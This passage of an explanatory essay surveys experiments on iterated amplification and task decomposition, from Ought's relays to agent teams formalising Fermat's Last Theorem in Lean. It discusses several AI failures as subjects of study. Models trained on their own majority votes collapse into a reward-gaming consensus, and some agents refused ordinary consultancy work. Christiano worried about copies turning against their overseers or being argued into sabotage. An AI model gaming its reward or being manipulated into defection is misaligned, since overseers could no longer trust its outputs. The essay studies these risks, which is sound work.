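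One player recalled opening a ten-page document that listed everything people had tried but gave no clear next step. Reading such a document could take the whole turn. The same player made the most progress when an earlier player had left a small job that made sense by itself. For example, one problem needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, and a player could write that in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem.

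Ought concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient at these problems than one person. It drew no firm conclusion about splitting up tasks, because it hadn't carefully compared the relay with people working alone, and some players couldn't have solved the problems under any conditions. Most players also tried only a few problems, although it usually took several attempts to learn to help the next player instead of rushing towards an answer.

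The 41-player chain shows how important it is to check the parts. The players could learn from the website that their final answer was wrong, but not which line of the program caused the error. Ought noticed that writing tests for individual subproblems seemed to help.

### Reading comprehension in 90 seconds

The relay arranged people in a line. Ought built a web application called Mosaic for work arranged as a tree of questions. Mosaic showed each participant one question without the rest of the tree, and the participant could answer it or write subquestions for others.

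In late 2018, Ought ran seven one-hour sessions, each with seven to ten participants from organisations such as OpenAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In six of them, participants worked on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test. They generally had 90 seconds for each piece of work.

Questions that take one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours when split up, so the participants finished only a few. Ought was confident that they could learn to solve such questions reliably with more practice and time. It described splitting up thought as "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", but suspected that the sessions hadn't yet reached the hardest part of the problem.

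The time limit made people frantic, so Ought came to prefer limiting how much they could read and write, for example to 400 characters of each. Ought also introduced "oracles", participants with unlimited time and the full background, who directly answered any subquestion that people could obviously split up. The other participants could then concentrate on subquestions where it was unclear whether people could do so. This saves a lot of labour, but it assumes the organisers can tell in advance which subquestions are easy to split.

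By October, Ought (2019) had switched from having participants produce answers in pieces to having them judge an expert's work in pieces. Judging is closer to what amplification needs, because an overseer can train a model by judging its answers without writing better ones. More than 60 people were taking part, for a total of over 150 hours a week, and each judge could read only 650 characters. Ought also tried using language models to split up questions automatically, and got 30 percent accuracy on Complex Web Questions, a standard AI test.

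In its next report, Ought (2020) described a test with short arguments for claims about film reviews. Without a breakdown of the argument, judges did no better than chance at telling true claims from false ones. When the argument had one or two levels of supporting claims and people judged it one step at a time, they did better than chance across a range of settings. People who see very little can therefore catch at least some bad arguments. However, Ought had fixed the structure of the arguments beforehand, so the judges didn't have to work out how to divide them. Ought called its analysis exploratory and acknowledged methodological limitations in the experiment.

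Ought later turned to forecasting and then to Elicit, an AI research assistant that finds and summarises academic papers. Its experiments left the main question open, partly because success would have been much stronger evidence for amplification than failure would have been against it. It would have been impressive if ten people had solved a very hard problem in 90-second pieces, but their failure would be little evidence about a tree with millions of workers, most of them AI models. Ought had always expected to automate much of the work.

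### Books summarised from summaries

In 2021, Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI split up the task of summarising a book, which one person could do, but only slowly. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, they trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise short passages of a book, then to summarise groups of those summaries, and so on until a single summary was left. People wrote example summaries and compared the model's attempts. They could do this one passage at a time without reading the whole book, which might have taken many hours.

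For the final test, people read 40 popular books published in 2020, too recent to be in GPT-3's training data, and rated the summaries from 1 to 7. Roughly 5 percent of the best model's summaries scored 6, about the average for a summary written by a person, and about 15 percent scored 5. Most were clearly worse than a person's, although they usually included important events.

The model often left out important details or missed the broader context, and its summaries could read like lists of events. This may be because the model decides what to keep from an early scene before the scene's significance becomes clear at the end. The researchers reduced the problem by showing the model its summaries of the preceding text along with each new passage.

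A simple program divided each book by length, so neither the model nor the people had to work out how to split the task. Current models can read a whole book at once, so most books no longer require this method. The result is still useful because no machine can check whether a summary is good, but people who had read the books could compare the assembled summary with what they remembered.

### Text too long for a model to read at once

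A more recent method lets the model choose how to split the task. In *Recursive Language Models* (2025), Alex Zhang, Tim Kraska and Omar Khattab store a long text in a programming environment instead of giving it to the model. The model receives the question and writes code to search the text or look at parts of it. It can also send a part to a fresh copy of itself with a question, then use the reply in its program. This closely resembles the shared-memory scheme in the appendix to Christiano's essay, in which the leader receives only the location of the question.

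The method worked on inputs about a hundred times longer than the model could otherwise read. In one of the hardest tests, the model had to search a long list for every pair of entries that met certain conditions. Doubling the length of the list roughly quadruples the number of possible pairs. GPT-5 scored less than 0.1 percent when it read the list in the usual way, and 58 percent with the new method.

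Nobody checked the copies' replies before the model combined them, so the gain didn't depend on having a checker for each part. But some of the gain had little to do with splitting up the thinking, because a version that could run code but couldn't consult copies of itself also beat the ordinary model on most of the tests. The questions also had fairly obvious divisions, since a model can label the entries in a list separately and then use a program to count or pair them. It is less obvious how to divide a task like judging a legal strategy.

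Yang and colleagues describe a trade-off between having people divide a task and having a model do it. A division fixed by people gives more consistent results and lets its designers build in checks for the model's known weaknesses, but it can't adapt to an unusual question. A model can adapt its division to each question, but it may skip a necessary subtask or add irrelevant ones. Many systems therefore combine the two, with people writing an outline and the model filling in the smaller steps.

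### Fermat's Last Theorem in 29,511 pieces

The largest projects of 2026 used this combination to formalise mathematics, which means rewriting a proof so that a computer can check every step. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof, 129 pages long, in 1995. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents took 11 days to write a complete version in Lean, a programming language for computer-checked proofs.

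Anthropic reports that the first attempts failed. The agents had some early success, but they soon lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026) adds that the agents lost track of which results depended on which and duplicated one another's work. *LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problems. It found that long formalisations fail not only because some steps are hard, but also because statements drift and repairs in one place damage work elsewhere.

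The project succeeded after the agents moved to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a shared graph of the statements they need to prove. An agent can prove a statement directly or split it into smaller ones, which become new entries in the graph. It can also write a proof that relies on the smaller statements before anyone has proved them. Other agents look in the graph for statements that are ready to work on. When someone proves the last statement that another depends on, the platform marks the dependent statement as proved too. On the final evening, proving one such statement completed the proof of the whole theorem within seconds.

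According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, the only mathematics people wrote was a one-line statement of the goal. They occasionally suggested priorities, such as finishing a theorem by the mathematician Barry Mazur soon. AI agents wrote, reviewed and proved the intermediate statements, and the final theorem relies on 29,511 of them.

However, the agents didn't have to discover the overall plan. Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on a blog about formalising mathematics, explains that the proof follows a 1995 account by Darmon, Diamond and Taylor. So mathematicians had already divided the theorem into its main parts, and the agents divided those further. This still required a lot of judgement, because published proofs leave out many steps that Lean needs.

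### A thousand agents and a much larger theorem

Anthropic then tried the same theorem without Prove2Me or a researcher to direct the work. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how one lead agent divided the work among 999 helpers, who could ask it about anything unclear. They claimed tasks and shared notes in an ordinary database. The team finished in 28.7 hours, wrote a third as much text as the first team, and produced a proof a seventh as long.

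This suggests that better agents need less specialised help to coordinate. It is weaker evidence about whether they can find a good way to divide the work themselves, because the researchers told them to prove the final theorem and 59 milestones leading to it. The researchers also supplied the definitions, a one-sentence sketch of the proof, and 47 smaller results that the first team had already proved.

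The company Axiom Math took on an even longer proof. In mathematics, a group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same, and finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The proof that mathematicians have a complete list of them runs to about 15,000 pages, written by roughly 100 people. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how engineers and mathematicians at the company directed dozens of agents for 24 days to put the proof into Lean. The staff gave the agents an initial plan organised around about 100 milestones. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues call this plan a blueprint in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

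| Project | Agents | Time | Lines of Lean | Source of the main division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat, first version | Dozens | 11 days | 13 million | A published account from 1995 |
| Fermat, second version | 1,000 | 28.7 hours | About 1.9 million | 60 statements from the researchers |
| Finite simple groups | Dozens | 24 days | 43.1 million | The original proof and a blueprint from the staff |

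These results strongly support the view that AI agents can do enormous tasks in parts. In each case people had worked out the main division beforehand, which fits Wentworth's claim that using a good division is easier than finding one. The results don't confirm his claim that finding one is too hard, because none of the teams had to look for one.

The agents also differed from the short-lived workers in HCH. The first team produced about six billion tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A third of that, divided among 1,000 agents, is an average of two million each, much more than a person could write in a day. Agents in the first project also knew what the whole team was trying to prove and could look at other parts of the work.

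This wider view sometimes saved a lot of time. One agent finished a step in two hours and sixteen minutes that the team had expected to take weeks. The agent attributed this mostly to a proof it had written days earlier, which already contained the difficult part in a different form. A newcomer who saw only the new step might not have known about the old proof. Prove2Me reduces this problem with descriptions that agents can search, but somebody still has to recognise that two differently worded statements are related.

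### What a proof checker makes unnecessary

In the Fermat project, a computer checked each proof against the statements it relied on, so an agent could use any result that passed without reading its proof. The relay players had no such check, so one bad line could spoil the work of everyone after it.

This protection is very valuable in a project this large. Suppose the agents had worked without a checker and got each theorem right 99.99 percent of the time. If errors were independent, the chance that all 29,511 were right would be about 5 percent. Some errors would not have ruined the result, but nobody would have known which ones mattered.

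A checker also limits the harm from a bad division. If an agent splits a theorem into two statements and one is false, the others waste time trying to prove it, but they can't complete the proof by that route, so the mistake doesn't lead to a false theorem. This happened several times in the first Fermat project. On the final day, a reviewing agent approved a false statement because it had argued about one case instead of working it out. Another agent calculated that case and found a counterexample before anyone tried to prove the statement.

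Checking each piece separately can miss circular reasoning. If one agent proves statement P by assuming Q, and another proves Q by assuming P, both proofs are valid, but together they prove neither P nor Q. Anthropic therefore had the whole collection checked again for such circles, and for any assumptions beyond Lean's standard axioms. A separate program confirmed that the final statement was Fermat's Last Theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) also advises people to test AI-written Lean code before relying on it.

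Once a proof has passed these tests, nobody has to judge whether the agents divided the problem sensibly. Someone does have to judge this in the tasks for which Christiano proposed amplification. Suppose a person asks helpers to plan a new railway line and splits the question into construction costs, passenger numbers and noise. If nobody asks about the bus routes that the city will close to pay for the line, every helper can answer correctly and the plan can still make travel worse for thousands of people. No step fails, so nothing exposes the omission, whereas a false mathematical statement would eventually cause a step to fail.

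People have sometimes managed very large divided projects without a machine to check the work. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof about finite simple groups in more than 500 articles, and they relied on expert readers to check it. When Axiom formalised the proof, most of the problems in the published work were small, such as misprints and missing conditions, but 34 were more substantial. The theorem was still correct, which shows that a long argument can survive quite a few faulty parts. But these mathematicians were specialists who could spend years on their part of the proof, and their field had unusually clear standards for what counts as a mistake.

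### Tasks with no checker

In 2026, Shen and colleagues tested an AI consultancy on business proposals, which no program can prove are good. Teams beat single agents on business value by a wide margin with Opus 4.1, but only narrowly with the newer Opus 4.5. The wide margin may be partly because some single agents refused the work, and a refusal has little business value. The narrow margin suggests that dividing the work added little once a single agent could already do it well.

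Nobody put the proposals into practice, so a team could have scored well by writing something more thorough or persuasive without giving better advice. The teams' lower ethics scores add to this worry, because a reader who saw only the business score would have concluded that the teams of Opus 4.1 agents were better overall.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat each other like tools, sending a clear request and getting back a clear result, and do worse as long-lived equals with no hierarchy. This is fairly encouraging for amplification, in which a person or a leader asks helpers specific questions. But a clear request can still leave out something important, as the managers' requests did in Shen and colleagues' teams.

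A more decisive experiment would give agents hard questions whose answers the researchers know but the agents can't check. The researchers would let the agents choose how to divide each question, then compare them with a single agent given the same total computation. *Recursive Language Models* comes fairly close, since the model chose how to divide each task and combined unchecked replies, but its questions mostly involved finding and comparing information in long texts. Questions that depend on weighing many considerations, like those in the consultancy, would be a harder test of whether combining partial answers produces good judgement.

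## Can a model be trained on improved answers when nothing else scores them?

When agents write a proof in Lean, a checker rejects invalid steps before anyone trains a model on them, but no such checker exists when a person and copies of an AI compare two transit plans. The next model learns from their answer whether or not it is right, so any improvement has to come from how they reached it.

### What the rules of Go contribute

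Both sides of the argument use AlphaGo Zero as a comparison. Given a position, its neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win. Before each move, the program searches through many possible continuations and usually finds a better move than the network's first suggestion. Training then adjusts the network to suggest that better move without searching. A search using the improved network finds still better moves, and the cycle repeats.

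Researchers call this expert iteration, because the slow search acts as an expert and the fast network as its apprentice. They have used it for Hex, Go, chess and shogi. In amplification, a person working with copies of the model replaces the search. Christiano and colleagues describe the two methods as very similar, except that theirs has no score independent of the overseer.

AlphaGo Zero's network also learns from who won each game. Suppose it rates a doomed group of stones as safe. A search that looks ten moves ahead relies on the network's estimate of the position it reaches, so it may repeat the mistake. But as the program plays on, it loses the stones and then the game, and training lowers the estimate. Training on results decided by the rules of Go therefore corrects errors that the network and the search share.

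Yudkowsky argues in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* that this score keeps AlphaGo aimed at winning. His imaginary Go network, which stops improving, has no such score. He points out that the lack of a score is also supposed to let amplification preserve a model's values, because nothing trains the model on an outside goal.

### Five puzzles without a score

In 2018, Christiano and colleagues tested whether the loop could work without an external score. Their model X was a small Transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models. A short hand-written program stood in for the human expert H. It could split questions and combine replies, but it relied on X to answer most of the smaller questions.

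Four processes ran at the same time:

1. The program H took a question, put subquestions to X one at a time and combined the replies, while the computer recorded each of H's decisions.
2. A second model, H′, learned to predict those decisions.
3. H′ took new questions and answered them with X's help, in the same way as H.
4. X learned to give the resulting answers in one step.

Learning to predict H takes far fewer examples than learning to solve the whole task. But H′ had to keep learning, because X's replies changed as X improved.

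| Task | Example question | How the program split it | Times the researchers consulted H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated shuffling | Where does an item end up after *k* identical shuffles? | Do half the shuffles, then the other half | 7,000 |
| Linked definitions | What is the value of a variable defined from two others? | Find the two values, then combine them | 6,000 |
| Pattern sums | What do the values for all strings matching 0\*\*1\*\* add up to? | Fill the first gap with 0, then with 1, and add the results | 10,000 |
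| Shortest path | How many one-way links lead from one point to another? | Find the next point and ask for the distance from there | 24,000 |
| Labelled trees | What label belongs to the tree containing this point? | Find a point nearer the label and ask about that one | 20,000 |

The shuffling task is the easiest to follow. Let σ be a rule that moves eight items as follows: 1 → 3 → 6 → 2 → 8 → 4 → 7 → 5 → 1. One shuffle takes item 1 to position 3, which one writes as σ(1) = 3. To find where it is after five shuffles, the program uses

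σ⁵(1) = σ(σ²(σ²(1)))

It gets σ²(1) = 6 from X, then σ²(6) = 8, and looks up σ(8), which is 4. Once X can do five shuffles, the same method gives eleven shuffles: σ⁵(1) is 4, σ⁵(4) is 6, and σ(6) is 2.

The program can work out two or three shuffles without X by looking up single shuffles. X learns those answers, which lets the program handle four to seven shuffles, then eight to fifteen, and so on up to 63. The team is slightly less accurate at each level than X was at the level below, because it needs several correct replies from X. X is slightly less accurate than the team it copies. These losses stayed small enough for X to learn the task.

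The shortest-path task differed because the program sometimes gave X the same question it was answering itself. To choose the first step of a route, the program got one suggestion from X and another either from X or by picking a neighbouring point at random. If both steps were possible, it used X's estimates of the remaining distances to choose the one that seemed closer to the destination. A random guess could therefore improve X's choice, much as search improves a move in Go, although nobody scored the finished route.

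X learned all five tasks nearly as fast as a model trained on the true answers. Amplification used about twice as much computation per question, because H′ and X had to produce the training answers as well as learn from them. Ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers, while the researchers consulted H at most 24,000 times for any task, a difference that would matter a great deal if H were a person.

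The experiment did not test the hardest part of amplification, because the researchers had programmed in valid ways to split every question. They also chose puzzles with known answers so that they could measure X's progress. When the program looked up a basic fact, such as σ(8), it always received the true value rather than X's guess. These facts and rules determine the right answer to a shuffling question, so the loop could find it without a score. Nobody has equally reliable rules for weighing a transit system's cost against its usefulness.

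### Learning from the most popular answer

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) later tried a much simpler loop with language models. The model answers a question 64 times, and the most common answer becomes the training label. The model is then trained on 32 of those attempts with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely, and attempts that match the label are rewarded. Voting serves as the amplification step and training as the distillation step. The loop involves no person and does not split the question into smaller ones.

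The researchers applied this to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 12.9 to 40.2 percent. Its average over four tests rose from 31.1 to 54.9, although it got slightly worse at graduate-level science questions. After training, a single attempt was also right more often than the original model's majority answer from 64 attempts, which is surprising because the model had only majority answers to learn from at the start.

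Part of the explanation is that a wrong label often leads to the right reward. Suppose the correct answer is 20, but the majority answer, which serves as the label, is 15. An attempt that answers 7 gets no reward, which is correct because 7 is also wrong. On the AIME problems, the first majority answers were right only 37 percent of the time, but 92 percent of the rewards were correct because the model's wrong answers were widely scattered.

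Training on one question also changes the model's answers to others, because the model uses the same parameters for all of them. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) found that in a training batch of practical size, a question's own label accounts for less than 1 percent of the change in the model's output on that question. Wrong labels that push the model in unrelated directions therefore mostly cancel out.

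To test this, they took true labels and reversed 20 percent of them at random. The expected change to the model still pointed in the same direction as with true labels. When they instead reversed 20 percent by a rule that favoured short answers, the similarity fell to 0.29, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. When the rule reversed 31 percent, the change pointed slightly the wrong way. Mistakes that come from one misconception are therefore much more harmful than the same number of unrelated mistakes.

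The same researchers trained one copy of a model on its own majority answers and another on true answers, then tested both on 500 mathematics problems that neither copy had trained on.

| Training labels | Gain when the model answers once | Gain in the majority of 64 answers |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own majority | 23.7 points | 2.6 points |
| True answers | 26.2 points | 9.9 points |

Self-training improved single answers almost as much as training on true labels did, so the distillation step worked well. But the majority answer hardly improved, so there was little left to distil in another round.

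Some of the gain in single answers may come from abilities the model already had rather than new mathematical ability. When Zuo and colleagues trained a smaller model on the easiest level of one test, its accuracy rose from 25.9 to 71.2 percent while its average answer shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624. Answers were limited to 3,072 tokens, so the original model may often have run out of tokens on problems it could otherwise have solved. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, also trained a model on 32 problems for which nearly all its majority answers were wrong, and it still improved on other problems. Wrong answers are unlikely to have taught it new mathematics, so the training probably brought out existing abilities.

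### How agreement replaces correctness

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) used almost the same method on a much larger set of 17,398 problems. At first the model improved about as fast as one trained on true answers. It peaked after 400 to 600 training steps, at about 75 percent of the performance that training on true answers eventually reached. Then its accuracy collapsed while its reward rose sharply. After the collapse, it wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question.

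A model whose attempts always give the same answer earns the highest possible reward, because the reward is based on agreement between attempts. The reward does not distinguish this from solving the problems.

He and colleagues compared five ways of rewarding a model for agreeing with itself or being confident. All five helped at first and then did harm. Better settings only delayed the decline, and even the most stable ones failed after about 1,000 steps. They also trained a model separately on each of 25 problems, rewarding confidence. In 22 cases, the model became more confident in its initial answer, whether or not that answer was correct.

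Their analysis explains why this happens. Let *p* be the share of attempts that give the majority answer. If training fully optimises the reward for one round, the new share is

p′ = cp / (cp + 1 − p)

where *c* is greater than 1 and depends on how freely training can change the model. Whether the answer is correct plays no part in the formula. Suppose *c* is 2, and on one question 40 percent of attempts give the same wrong answer while 35 percent are correct.

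| Round | Attempts giving the popular wrong answer | Attempts giving the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 35% |
| 1 | 57% | 25% |
| 2 | 73% | 16% |
| 3 | 84% | 9% |
| 5 | 96% | 3% |

Each step of real training moves the model in the same direction, but only part of this distance. After five rounds, the model looks far more reliable if judged by its consistency, but it almost never gives the correct answer.

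As with voting alone, more votes can't correct a model whose most common answer is wrong. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, therefore addressed only the error from taking too few samples, by giving less weight to questions with close votes. Their method matched or beat the best earlier one in 24 of 30 comparisons, but training still collapsed on the 2025 AIME problems with two of the five models.

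The formula shows how a wrong answer can come to dominate a model's answers to one question, but not why a collapsed model gives the same answer to every question. The number of training problems seems to matter, since He et al. found that training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation. Some parameters affect only a few answers, while others push every answer the same way, for example towards a favourite number. If there are *N* problems, the parameters specific to one problem receive only 1/*N* of the training signal, but a shared parameter receives a signal from all of them. With few problems, the model settles on a separate answer to each before the shared preference has time to grow. With many, the shared preference wins. In Ding's simplified model, collapse begins at roughly

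N = ln(1/δ) / (λ²G)

Here δ is the size of the accidental preference at the start, λ measures how strongly the shared parameter moves each answer, and G is larger when the model starts out less certain. Doubling λ therefore cuts the safe number of problems to about a quarter. In a small Transformer, removing the shared influence prevented collapse, and restoring it brought collapse back. The theory was less accurate for individual runs, underestimating how often they would collapse.

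This result is compatible with the finding that wrong labels cancel out in a large batch. Wilson and colleagues found that the errors from different training steps had a small part in common, and that they added up slightly faster than unrelated errors would. This did little damage over the 20 steps they studied, but even a small shared error could become a strong habit over several hundred steps.

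Self-training doesn't always help at first, either. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) describes training a model to read charts using its own majority answers as labels. The accuracy of its majority answers fell in every run, by 10.4 to 27.2 points on types of chart it hadn't trained on. On scatter plots, where its majority answers had often been wrong at the start, the model repeated its mistakes more consistently.

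### What the improved answers have to add

Shafayat and colleagues could avoid the worst of the collapse by checking the model against true answers to 1 percent of the problems and stopping training when its accuracy peaked. Training was also more stable when they took all the labels from the original model and never updated them. Fixing the labels is sensible, but it gives up the loop's main advantage, which is that a better model produces better labels. Amplification needs a way to make each round's answers more accurate, and a few studies have found one.

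One way is to check answers when checking is easier than solving. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a false answer can win a larger share of the vote in each round, and uses a tool to correct this. He and colleagues had models check their own solutions to puzzles that involve combining given numbers to reach a target. Finding a combination is hard, but checking one takes only simple arithmetic. At first the model learned to produce wrong answers that passed its own checks, but the checks recovered, and its real performance kept rising. A model already trained to follow instructions improved from just over 60 percent to more than 80 percent. A less trained version succeeded with only one of two wordings of the checking instructions, so even a check that is easy in principle helps only if the model can carry it out.

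Another way is to have the model solve easier problems first, which is closer to Christiano's original idea. In *Simplify, Agree, Distill* (2026), a model that is unsure about a problem writes a few simpler related ones, solves each several times and keeps those it answers consistently. A copy that can see these worked examples then teaches a copy that can't. This raised scores by 13.2 and 22.7 points in two comparisons, while the same kind of training with correct solutions to the original problems raised them by 5.3 and 8.5. The method still uses agreement as a substitute for checking correctness, but on problems the model is more likely to get right.

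The loop can add knowledge only if the amplified answers are more accurate than the model's own for some reason other than being its most common answers. The extra accuracy can come from facts the model looks up, valid reasoning steps or reliable checks. The remaining errors must not all push the model in the same direction, or training will teach it to repeat them. A team built from the newly trained model must also be able to improve on that model's answers again, which majority voting largely failed to do.

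Yudkowsky is right that training needs some source of correction, like the final score in Go. The 2018 puzzles show that true facts and valid rules for combining them can be enough. In Christiano's proposal, the person is supposed to provide much of the correction by asking useful questions and noticing when the replies are inconsistent. The majority-vote experiments had no such person, so their failures don't show that amplification would fail, but something similar could happen if the person comes to accept whatever most of the helpers agree on.

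## Do mistakes and manipulation grow or shrink with each round?

Splitting a question among more helpers creates more places for something to go wrong. Suppose each copy of an AI behaves badly 1 percent of the time, at random, and a person combines ten copies so that one bad copy spoils the result. All ten behave well with probability 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4 percent, so the team fails 9.6 percent of the time. If a new model learns to reproduce the team, failures included, then a team of ten copies of that model fails 63 percent of the time. After one more round, the team fails 99.996 percent of the time.

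A much more reliable model only delays this. If it starts with a failure rate of one in a million, the rate still reaches 63 percent after six rounds.

Christiano described this problem in October 2016. By "failure" he mainly meant a copy turning against the people it works for, which is worse than a copy making an arithmetic error. He thought the problem would be less severe if the model learned from an overseer's scores instead of imitating the team. An overseer who fails 1 percent of the time changes an action's average score by only about 0.01, so the model should still avoid anything the overseer strongly disapproves of. But training is never perfect, and he thought cascading failures could make it unworkable to build a powerful aligned agent out of weak ones.

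### Three copies and a vote

His remedy is reliability amplification, which combines copies that occasionally fail at random into a group that fails less often. Three copies discuss what to do, and each proposes an action. Each copy then marks which of the three proposals it approves, and the group picks at random from those with the most approvals.

Let ε be the chance that any one copy is bad. The chance that at least two of the three are bad is about 3ε², or 0.03 percent when ε is 1 percent. Christiano accepts that the group fails in that case. Exactly one copy is bad about 3 percent of the time. If the group then chose a proposal at random, it would pick the bad one in a third of these cases and fail about 1 percent of the time, no better than a single copy. The gain therefore depends on the good copies being better than chance at recognising good proposals. If they always recognise them,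 voting reduces the failure rate from ε to about 3ε².

The table shows what happens if three copies that vote in this ideal way fill each of a team's ten places, and one failed place still spoils the result.

| Round | No voting, starting at 1% | Ideal voting, starting at 1% | Ideal voting, starting at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1% | 1% | 5% |
| 1 | 9.6% | 0.30% | 7.0% |
| 2 | 63% | 0.027% | 13% |
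| 3 | 99.996% | 0.0002% | 39% |

With these numbers, failures shrink if the first model fails less than about one time in 30, and grow if it fails more often. Christiano expected the real gain to be smaller. If the good copies let a bad proposal through one time in ten, a vote cuts a failure rate of 1 percent to 0.32 percent, and the ten-place team fails 3.2 percent of the time, more often than the first model. Further votes among teams of three, and then among teams of those teams, would lower the ten-place team's failure rate to 0.3 percent, but each place would need 27 copies.

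Engineers have long protected computers from faults by running a calculation three times and taking the majority result. Christiano gives several reasons why this is harder with agents. One is that a question about what to do, unlike a calculation, may have many good answers. Suppose each copy picks at random from 99 good answers and one bad one. If the copies with good answers can't agree on one of them, nothing distinguishes the bad answer from the rest, and the failure rate stays at 1 percent.

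Agreement is even harder when the copies must make a series of decisions. Three good copies may each have a different long-term plan. If the group adopts the first step of one plan, only the copy that made the plan can continue it, and the others can't take over if that copy later fails. The copies would have to develop a shared plan that any of them could continue.

The copies also need to be about equally capable. Two friendly people can't safely outvote a malicious superintelligence, because it could talk them into a proposal whose dangers they don't see. And a copy that also criticises other proposals has less time to develop its own.

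So voting makes the group more reliable but less capable, while capability amplification does the opposite. Christiano wanted to alternate them and come out ahead on both. Suppose a voting step divides the failure rate by R and lowers capability by Δ, while a capability step multiplies the failure rate by R′ and raises capability by Δ′. Both can improve if

Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R

With base-10 logarithms, the left side is the capability gained for each tenfold increase in failures, and the right side is the capability lost for each tenfold reduction. For example, suppose a capability step adds 3 points and multiplies failures by 10, while a voting step subtracts 2 points and divides failures by 100. The left side is then 3 and the right side is 1. Three capability steps and two voting steps together add 5 points and cut failures to a tenth. If a voting step subtracted 7 points instead, the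 right side would be 3.5, and no mixture of steps would improve both capability and failures.

Christiano thought it quite plausible, but far from certain, that some procedure would meet this condition. The formula also treats R and Δ as constants, but a vote may become less effective as the proposals get harder to judge.

### A million moves without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) uses voting to help a language model solve the Towers of Hanoi, a children's puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another. The player may move only one disk at a time and may never place a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575. A model that gets 1 percent of moves wrong would fail, on average, after about 100 moves.

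The researchers gave every move to new copies of GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model. Each copy saw the positions of the disks, the previous move and a rule for choosing the next one. At least three copies answered, and the researchers added more until one answer led every other by three votes. The next copies started from the position in the winning answer.

If each copy is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong copies give the same wrong answer, then the first answer to lead by *k* votes is right with probability

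1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

Raising this to the power of 1,048,575 gives the chance of getting every move right, provided the errors are independent.

| Lead required (*k*) | Whole task, if copies err 1 time in 1,000 | Whole task, if copies err 1 time in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Practically 0 | Practically 0 |
| 2 | 35% | Practically 0 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 34% |
| 4 | Above 99.99% | 98.9% |

One or two extra votes turn near-certain failure into near-certain success. The required lead grows very slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of the task's length.

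In the experiment, the copies got every move right by voting, but their individual errors weren't fully independent. Copies were wrong about one time in 1,000 when they answered briefly, but about one time in ten when an answer ran past 700 tokens, often because the copy was arguing in circles. Meyerson and colleagues therefore threw away answers that were very long or badly formatted. Before they did this, the first two votes were both wrong much more often than the one or two moves, at most, that they would have expected if errors were independent.

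One move needed 18 votes. The lists of disks ran from bottom to top, but some copies read one list from the wrong end, so they thought disk 14 was on top of its peg and tried to put disk 13 on it. The correct answer eventually won.

The puzzle avoids nearly all of the difficulties that Christiano listed. Each move has exactly one right answer, so a program can count votes by matching identical replies. The copies are equally capable, don't need to discuss anything, and don't need a plan beyond the rule. The researchers had also decided in advance what counted as a step, and a copy needed no information about the previous half a million steps except where the disks were. Few tasks outside mathematics and programming divide into steps so cleanly.

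Meyerson and colleagues distinguish carrying out a plan from having the insight to make one, and they used the puzzle to test only whether copies could carry out a plan. In a smaller experiment on multiplication, copies also proposed ways to split up each problem and voted on them. With enough votes, they solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and 95 percent of those with two six-digit numbers. This is encouraging, but a multiplication problem has one right answer and there are well-known ways to split it up.

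*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) treats the million-move result as evidence that, in general, small steps and cross-checking together can keep errors close to zero. Its main analysis doesn't extend to debates between language models, whose messages can be persuasive and confidently wrong. Such messages are also a problem for amplification, because the person and the helpers spend most of their time reading one another's conclusions.

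### Arguments that fool every copy

The experiments on training with majority votes showed that more votes don't correct a mistake most copies share. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) uses the term "confabulation consensus" for cases where agents with the same training settle on the same wrong answer, often for similar reasons.

Christiano was most concerned about attacks, his term for inputs that reliably make a copy stop cooperating. A clever argument might persuade someone to sabotage the group's work, and the same argument would then persuade all ten copies of that person if each saw it. A model that learns to imitate the person would probably have the same weakness. Security amplification means combining copies into a group that is harder to manipulate than any one of them. Christiano hoped to do this by splitting each question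 into pieces too simple to contain an attack.

To make this more precise, he needed a measure of how complex a query is. Imagine asking a well-meaning person to make up a query at random, and let µ(Q) be the chance that they come up with Q. The complexity of Q is then

k(Q) = −log µ(Q)

With logarithms to base 2, the unit is bits. A query that turns up once in 1,024 attempts has a complexity of 10 bits, and one that turns up once in a million has about 20.

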